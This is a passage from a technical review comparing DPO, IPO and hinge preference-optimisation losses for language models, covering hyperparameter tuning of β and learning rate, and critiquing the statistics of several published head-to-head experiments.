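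On the combined score of all benchmarks, even the agreement among the larger models mostly disappeared, with a correlation of −0.02 between 8B and 14B. Knowing that two models were similar in size was therefore not enough to predict whether a setting would carry over from one to the other.

They then repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table shows the settings with the best combined scores. Regret measures how far each of these falls short of the best setting on the other dataset, from 0 if it was also the best there to 1 if it was the worst.

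| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

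At 8B and 14B, the best setting on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. Mahadik and colleagues treat this as sensitivity to the preference data, but the length of training also changed. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one pass took about 469 steps, compared with 2,031 on Dolci. Under AdamW, how far the weights can move depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For the best 8B and 14B settings, this product is 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback, so the higher learning rate on UltraFeedback may just compensate for the shorter run.

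Run length can't easily explain the change in β. If the runs with high learning rates on Dolci had just trained too far, the smallest β should have made the problem worse, since it allows the largest margins. But the worst of the nine settings at 8B and 14B combined the highest learning rate with β = 0.04, the largest shared value. A fairer comparison of the datasets would use the same number of training pairs from each.

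### Why training metrics are poor guides

Comparing settings by validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out pairs, takes the least compute. The setting with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the automatic tests. If the scores were evenly spread, a random choice would have an average regret of 0.5. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat score.

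Because the scale of the DPO loss depends on β, Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates at a fixed β. The correlation between lower loss and a higher combined score was −0.67 at 0.6B, close to zero at 4B and 0.67 at 14B, so even at a fixed β the loss did not reliably predict the combined score. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only a few learning rates.

The share of pairs with a positive Δ doesn't have this scale problem, since multiplying Δ by β leaves its sign unchanged. At a fixed β, this share on the training data predicted the combined score almost perfectly at 0.6B and 1.7B, but the correlations at 4B, 8B and 14B were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little or no relationship between this measure and win rate for DPO and hinge. They found a weak positive relationship for IPO, but it came entirely from larger models doing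 better on both measures and disappeared within each model size.

Chat benchmarks gave more consistent rankings than the automatic tests. The average correlation between two chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, depending on the model, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for the automatic tests. Some disagreement among the automatic tests is expected because they cover different abilities. A second judge from another model family produced almost the same chat rankings from 1.7B upwards, with correlations of at least 0.90. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality for the judges to separate. If so, tuning on the smallest model would partly fit one judge's noise.

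### Choosing settings for a new model

Mahadik and colleagues recommend tuning the learning rate and β together on the target model and dataset, and choosing the settings using several benchmarks that match the model's intended use. If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, they advise extending the grid. They studied only DPO and leave other losses to future work, so they tested no range for IPO or hinge.

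The margin formulas can give a starting range for β. The table shows the β values at which hinge and IPO have the same best margin as DPO on pairs with 80% agreement. These values apply to summed log-probabilities and the library form of IPO.

| β for DPO | Best margin | β for hinge | β for IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 139 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.03 | 46 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
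| 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

These rows are starting points for a search, not predicted optima. Tang and colleagues' results with hinge show that equal targets can produce different amounts of drift. The upper rows also depend on training lasting long enough to approach such large margins.

Steps by a roughly constant factor, as in the table, cover the range better than equal steps. Hugging Face's *Comparing DPO with IPO and KTO* is a collection of chat models from a scan that used β values of 0.01 and then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The scan included a Zephyr model and OpenHermes, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on AI feedback with DPO, IPO and a third preference loss, KTO. The target of summed IPO drops from 50 to 5 between the first two β values, and the other eight reduce it to 0.56. Most of the runs therefore test small movements, and none tests a target between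 5 and 50.

The same values of β had a different effect after Hugging Face switched IPO to averaged log-probabilities. At an average margin of 0.25 per token, IPO's push is still close to full strength at β = 0.1, but 45% below it at β = 0.9. Since Adam cancels most of the change in scale, the lower values of β should give nearly the same model. Similar results across those values would not show that IPO is insensitive to β in general.

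Stopping poor runs early reduces the compute needed for a proper search. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking on the combined score after 600 steps, about 30% of training, had a correlation of 0.85 with the final ranking at 4B and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the setting ranked first after 600 steps also finished first, whereas the best setting from 1.7B finished last. Rankings can be unstable earlier in training. With the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation with the final ranking on chat benchmarks rose from 0.08 after about 20% of training to 0.72 after 30%.

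Their 14B runs averaged about 165 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so nine full runs would take nearly 1,500 chip-hours. Stopping all nine at 30% and finishing only the best two would take about 680, not counting evaluation. The study took its early checkpoints from runs whose learning-rate schedule was set for the full length. A developer who copies the method should also set the schedule for a full run and stop the run early, because a shorter schedule would lower the learning rate sooner and might change the ranking.

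Automated search can help further if the budget allows it. Mahadik and colleagues simulated five search methods on curves fitted to their results. With two runs at a time and a time limit of eight full runs, conformalised quantile regression beat random search on all four types of fitted curve. This method predicts the score of an untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. With a time limit of one full run, no method was detectably better than random choice, because most of the time had passed before the methods had enough results to learn from.

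## Experiments that compare the losses head to head

Choosing between hinge, DPO and IPO requires a careful hyperparameter search for each loss and enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from chance. Published comparisons rarely have both, and few include all three losses.

### Twenty losses at fixed settings

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 training methods in one code base so that two runs could differ only in the loss. The largest experiment compared DPO with 19 alternatives, including IPO and the reference-normalised hinge. Qwen 2.5 Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters, generated its own preference pairs from the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and Li then measured its accuracy on the 1,319 test problems. DPO and IPO both used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Li ran each loss with five random seeds.

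| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.87% | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. With 19 comparisons, about one would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck, so Li divided the threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. No alternative was significantly better than DPO at that threshold, but SimPO, the length-averaged logistic loss without a reference model, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes accuracy by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size, and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

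Li did not tune the settings for each loss, reasoning that most practitioners use published defaults. That is a fair description of common practice, but the lack of tuning limits what we can conclude from the ranking. At β = 0.1, IPO has a target margin of 5, while DPO has no fixed target. Li also ran SimPO at β = 0.1, although its results in the *RePO* experiments were still improving above β = 1. The only significant result among the 19 may therefore be due more to a poorly chosen setting than to the loss itself.

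The runs were also short, at about 150 weight updates each according to the published configuration. If most margins stayed below 5, DPO and hinge would have trained almost the same model, because DPO's gradient shrinks by only a quarter between Δ = 0 and Δ = 5, and AdamW cancels the constant factor of two between the two losses' gradients. IPO's gradient falls to zero over the same range. We would therefore expect DPO and hinge to tie in short runs and IPO to differ, which matches the table. Li does not report the margins, so this explanation is a guess.

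### What five runs can detect

Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but this can't be right when the standard deviation across runs is 2.3 points. With five runs for each of two losses, the standard error of the difference between their means is 2.3 × √(2/5), or about 1.5 points, which is larger than the difference to be detected.

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For a difference of 1 point, the power here is about 10% at the ordinary threshold of 0.05 and about 1% at Li's stricter one. For 80% power, the true difference would need to be about 4.7 points at the ordinary threshold and 8 at the stricter one. Detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power would take more than 80 runs per loss.

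The confidence interval for hinge runs from 3.3 points worse than DPO to 3.5 points better, and the interval for IPO runs from 0.2 points worse than DPO to 5.4 points better. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that the difference is at most 1 point.

The correction for 19 comparisons is right for someone who searches the whole list for a winner. A reader who only wants to know whether IPO beats DPO is making one comparison and could use a significance threshold of 0.05, which IPO also narrowly misses.

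A bug also made the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data ignore the random seed, so runs with different seeds saw the same pairs in the same order. In a separate set of runs, DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% under three different seeds. That is hard to reconcile with the 2.27-point spread in the table of 20 losses, and the source of that spread is unclear.

Li corrected the bug and retrained five of the methods with three seeds each. Hinge was not among them. The results for the other two losses were:

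| Loss | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.54% | 52.16% | 52.01% | 52.24% |
| DPO | 49.58% | 49.43% | 48.22% | 49.08% |

The worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. The means differ by 3.2 points with a standard error of about 0.46, and a t-test on the six numbers gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. Li describes these methods as a cluster and takes the result as support for the claim that the loss has little impact, but the 3.2-point difference is three times the impact Li assigns to the loss.

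The standard error of 0.46 covers only the variation between training runs. With 1,319 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of questions adds an error of about 1.4 points to a single score. Part of this error cancels when the models are compared, because both answered the same questions. Still, IPO is more likely to win again on these questions than on new ones.

IPO's runs also ended closer together than those of the other four methods. Its finite target could explain this by stopping every run at a similar distance from the reference model, but nobody has tested this.

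With 7 billion parameters the order reversed, with DPO scoring 83.85% and IPO 81.35%. The evidence is much weaker here. Li had only enough memory to train LoRA adapters at this size, and the bug made repeated runs identical, so each figure is effectively from one run. The gap of 2.5 points is 33 questions. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the choice of questions alone would give the gap a standard error of about 1.5 points. Extracting the final answers from the text more leniently reduces the gap to 1.9 points.

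The reversal may be real, or the single fixed β may suit different losses at different model sizes. On three general reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the training data, DPO and IPO had nearly identical averages, 0.02 points apart at 1.5B and 0.4 at 7B.

### Tuning β separately for DPO and IPO

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight losses, including DPO and IPO but not hinge, and tuned the hyperparameters separately for each. For DPO and IPO they tried at least six values of β, from about 0.001 to 0.1 or 0.2, each with three or four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days, compared with roughly ten for Li's.

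The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, general chat with UltraFeedback, and mathematics with verifiable answers. The table gives the best β for each loss and the resulting scores. For the summary score, GPT-4o judged 500 comparisons between the trained model's summaries and reference summaries, and the score is the share that the model won. The chat score is from Arena-Hard, and the mathematics score is an average over six benchmarks.

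| Model and task | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO | Score, DPO | Score, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.003 | 0.001 | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% |

The largest gap is half a point. In all four rows, and in two further chat experiments with Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, the best β for IPO was lower than the best β for DPO by a factor of 2 to 10. The margin formulas predict a factor of about 4 for pairs with 60–80% agreement and 9 at 99%, so these results are good evidence that β needs converting between the two losses. Using the same β for both can distort a comparison, because IPO's best settings in the table correspond to targets of 100, 500, 10 and 100, while β = 0.1 gives a target of 5.

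With targets this large, the shape of the loss may have little effect on training. Suppose margins in the 8B chat experiment lay between −100 and 100. Over that range, IPO's gradient with respect to the margin at β = 0.001 runs from 120% to 80% of its starting value, and DPO's at β = 0.003 from 115% to 85%. Both losses would weight the pairs almost equally, and Adam would cancel the difference in scale, so the two training runs would be nearly identical. Margins of this order are realistic, since Kruzhilov measured averages of 75 to 152 at β between 0.002 and 0.01, though with a different model and optimiser. If so, the losses tie because tuning moves both of them to settings where they are almost the same function.

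That can't fully explain the summarisation results. At Δ = 50, DPO with β = 0.05 has only 15% of its initial gradient left, while IPO with β = 0.005 still has half. The models still did equally well, perhaps because the task was easy. Models trained with seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of their comparisons, which left little room for any of them to do better than the rest.

Li also tested Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K. DPO led in both studies, by 2.5 points with fixed settings and by 0.6 points (82.95% against 82.36%) after tuning. Tuning is only one possible reason for the smaller gap, because the studies also differed in the starting checkpoint, the training pairs and the use of LoRA.

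The near-ties are more informative than Li's because the uncertainty is smaller. On Arena-Hard, each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±2 points, so a difference of more than about 2.5 points between DPO and IPO is unlikely. In mathematics, the difference at 14B is 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, but that standard error understates the uncertainty. Gorbatovski and colleagues average over four seeds, but they also report a spread for the untrained base model, so the seeds evidently changed the answers sampled during testing. They don't report how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

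Picking the best setting after seeing the test scores adds another bias. If all the settings for a loss were equally good and chance moved each score by about 1 point, the best of 18 runs would score about 1.8 points above their average, and the best of 264 about 2.8 points above. DPO and IPO had 18 combinations each on Llama, so the bias is about the same for both. SimPO had a much larger grid on the mathematics task, with up to 264 combinations at 7B and additional ones at 14B, which would favour it slightly. To check that a single lucky run did not decide the ranking, Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the top three settings for each method at 8B and found the same pattern.

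For Llama 8B chat, the best learning rate for both DPO and IPO was 10⁻⁶, the highest rate tested, so a higher one might have improved the results of either loss.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found one difference that tuning doesn't remove. Losses that depend on the gap between the two answers, such as DPO and IPO, did better than losses that score each answer separately. With the 8B model, each of the four losses in the first group beat each of the four in the second on all the reported chat measures. If the grouping had no effect, a split this clean would have a probability of 1 in 70. The reference-normalised hinge depends only on Δ, so it belongs with DPO and IPO, but Gorbatovski et al. didn't train a model with it.

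Cal-DPO adds a separate target for each answer to the DPO loss. It clearly beat DPO in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods, DPO scored 19.0% on Arena-Hard with the 8B model, against 15.2% for Cal-DPO, and 32.8% in mathematics with the 14B model, against 31.0%. An improvement over an untuned baseline may disappear once the baseline is tuned.

A loss with a target for each answer may use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't help to rank the answers. This would matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and no loss does well on very hard ones. A toy experiment with a tiny network supports this idea.

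### All three losses on Gemma 2B

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) has the most runs of these comparisons, more than 3,500. It covers 17 algorithms according to the abstract, though the table of win rates lists 18. They include all three losses, with hinge in the form of SLiC. The model was Gemma with 2 billion parameters. Each algorithm was run with 27 combinations of settings per task, from three learning rates, three weights for a KL penalty and three values of one setting specific to that algorithm.

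A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then judged the best version of each against the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

With 200 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 3.5 points, so random variation in which prompts were chosen can't easily explain the gaps of 18 points between DPO and IPO on the dialogues or 21 points between DPO and SLiC on the summaries. Spangher and colleagues name DPO and IPO among the top performers overall, which fits the results on the summaries but not IPO's result on the dialogues.

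Three features of the design make it hard to attribute the gaps to the shape of the loss. The DPO runs used new preferences collected during training, and the paper doesn't report this for IPO or SLiC. For SLiC, the search varied the weight of the cross-entropy term (0.5, 1 and 2) but not the hinge's margin. Equal search budgets also don't guarantee a fair comparison, because a grid can cover the useful range for one loss and miss it for another.

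β also does not have its usual meaning here, because both lists of settings include 0. With β = 0, the standard DPO loss is constant and gives no gradient, while IPO's target is infinite. Spangher and colleagues describe their β as a regularisation weight, which would make sense for IPO if they used the form −Δ + βΔ². This is the conference version of the loss without its constant term, and at β = 0 it reduces to −Δ, which has no target. Their best IPO setting for the dialogues was β = 0. If this reading is correct, the model that won 51% was trained without the squared term, and the result is weak evidence about IPO as normally defined.

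The judge also adds uncertainty, since Spangher and colleagues estimate that it picks the right answer 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of the comparisons, so a score of 69% would be nearly perfect. The mistakes probably aren't random, and the judge probably favours some styles. The selection of runs could add to this. The first filter used reward and word overlap with a reference text, and some runs earned high rewards while producing the same output repeatedly.

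### Answers sampled during training

In online training, the current model writes two new answers to each prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The hinge, DPO and IPO losses use this pair instead of one from a fixed dataset, but their formulas stay the same.

In March 2024, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* compared online versions of DPO, IPO and the reference-normalised hinge. The judge was a preference model with 3 billion parameters, which gave a probability p that the first answer was better. Each pair then counted in both orders, weighted by p and 1 − p. For IPO, the average works out as

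$$p\Big(\Delta-\frac1{2\beta}\Big)^2+(1-p)\Big(-\Delta-\frac1{2\beta}\Big)^2=\Delta^2-\frac{2p-1}{\beta}\,\Delta+\frac1{4\beta^2}.$$

The first term penalises squared margins. Because the answers come from the current model, this term's gradient is proportional to that of the KL divergence, by the earlier result from Tang and colleagues. The second term rewards answers that are preferred to the model's own. On average, online IPO therefore follows the same gradient as a game in which the model plays against a copy of itself, with a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. Training stops changing the model at a Nash equilibrium, where no other model would do better against it once the KL penalty is counted.

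Online DPO has no such property in general. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO, as it is of offline DPO. With only two possible answers, the two methods share a stationary point only if judges prefer neither answer. So in principle, the losses differ more with fresh sampling than on a fixed dataset where both rank answers by win rate.

The experiment used a summarisation model with 770 million parameters. The researchers tried β values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps over a 30,000-step run, and picked the best checkpoint by comparing each with one fixed model trained by reinforcement learning. They then retrained with three seeds at the chosen settings and compared the results on different prompts. Using separate prompts and runs for selection and testing avoids most of the bias from reporting the best of many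 scores.

PaLM 2, the final judge, preferred IPO's summaries to DPO's and to hinge's in 60.8% of comparisons each. It preferred DPO's to hinge's in 49.3%. The standard deviation across the nine pairings of seeds was 2.5 to 4 points. If most of that variation comes from differences between training runs, the standard error of the averages is about 2 points, so IPO's lead is much larger than the noise.

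The chosen settings were β = 1 for IPO, 5 for DPO and 10 for hinge. For a pair with 80% agreement, these give best margins of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.1, respectively. DPO and IPO thus had almost the same target for such pairs, although DPO's β was five times IPO's. Hinge did best at the largest β in the grid, so a larger one might have improved it further.

IPO's lead is harder to explain because the tuned settings are similar. Near Δ = 0, DPO at β = 5 is almost the same parabola as IPO at β = 1.25, so the two should have behaved alike on most pairs. The difference may come from pairs on which the preference model was nearly certain. At a preference probability of 99%, the best margin is 0.92 for DPO and 0.49 for IPO. The choice of checkpoint may also explain the difference, as may the coarse grid, in which neighbouring values differ by a factor of 2 to 5. The result is solid for these models, but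 it comes from one task and one small model, and it's not clear that the squared loss caused it.

The online versions of DPO and IPO also clearly beat their offline versions. The researchers warn that the setting "favours tremendously online methods", because the SFT model could already write good summaries and so could learn from its own samples immediately. The online models probably also had an advantage because their training and test prompts were both news articles, whereas the dataset of preference pairs consisted of Reddit summaries.

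Later results point the same way but don't isolate the effect of sampling either. In Li's experiments at 1.5B, a reinforcement learning method that samples four answers per problem reached 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO in the corrected runs, but it used about eight times as much computing time and learned from rewards on new answers instead of stored pairs. Imitation of the correct solutions scored 54.4%, so DPO was a weak baseline on this task. At 0.5B, the reinforcement learning method scored 32.5% and DPO 34.0%. A model that rarely solves a problem has few good samples to learn from, which would explain why the advantage appeared only at the larger size.

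Gorbatovski and colleagues restrict their conclusions to fixed datasets for this reason. They found that DPO and IPO performed almost equally well, which doesn't contradict IPO's lead in online training.

### Does the choice of loss matter?

The table sets the designs side by side.

| Study | Losses | Model and data | Tuning | Repeats | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | DPO, IPO, hinge | Qwen 2.5, mainly 1.5B; GSM8K | None | 5 seeds with a bug, then 3 corrected | Correct answers | IPO 3.2 points above DPO at 1.5B and 2.5 below at 7B; no clear difference between hinge and DPO |
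| Gorbatovski and colleagues | DPO, IPO | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 3B to 14B; summaries, chat, mathematics | β and learning rate for each loss | No repeated training reported | GPT-4 models; correct answers in mathematics | Gaps of 0.5 points or less in the four tests above |
| Spangher and colleagues | Online DPO, IPO, SLiC | Gemma 2B; summaries, dialogues | 27 combinations for each, but not hinge's margin | None reported | Gemma 7B, about 70% accurate | DPO level with IPO on summaries and 18 points ahead on dialogues; SLiC close to the SFT model |
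| *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* | Online DPO, IPO, hinge | T5 model, 770M; summaries of news | 5 values of β for each | 3 seeds | PaLM 2 | IPO preferred to each of the others in 61% of comparisons |

The argument that the choice of loss hardly matters is based on the second row, the similar peaks that Tang and colleagues found for six losses, and the small differences between logistic and hinge in Liu and colleagues' tests. The formulas give good reason to expect this, because once each loss has its own β, the losses differ mainly in how they weight the pairs, and at the small β values that often perform best, the weights are almost equal.

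The opposite case, that the choice of loss matters, relies on the other three rows, but most of the large gaps there have another possible cause. In Li's experiments DPO and IPO shared one β, as they did in Hugging Face's scan. In Spangher and colleagues' benchmark the source of the answers may have differed between losses. Only the 2024 online comparison both tuned β for each loss and repeated the training, and it found a clear winner. That result counts against the view that the loss never matters, and the small size of the model is not enough to explain it.

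The disagreement is partly about which comparison matters. A developer who can run a full hyperparameter search needs to compare the best models that each loss can produce, and on fixed datasets those look very similar for DPO and IPO. For a developer who will train once at the default β, Li's corrected runs suggest that the choice of loss can change accuracy by 3 points, in a direction that may depend on model size. That difference is not negligible, since many papers in the field report gains of that size.

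Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, found DPO more stable and more effective than its variants for imitating the style of individual users, and built their method on it. They chose their synthetic preference pairs from the model's own samples, and choosing the pairs differently might favour a different loss.

The evidence on hinge is the weakest of the three. Li tested it at a single setting, Spangher and colleagues did not vary its margin, and its best β in the online comparison was at the edge of the grid. A comparison on a modern model would need to search over hinge's target margin as widely as over the β of DPO and IPO, then repeat training several times at the best setting for each loss. If runs varied by 0.75 points, as DPO's did in Li's corrected experiment, about nine runs per loss would detect a 1-point difference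 with 80% power.
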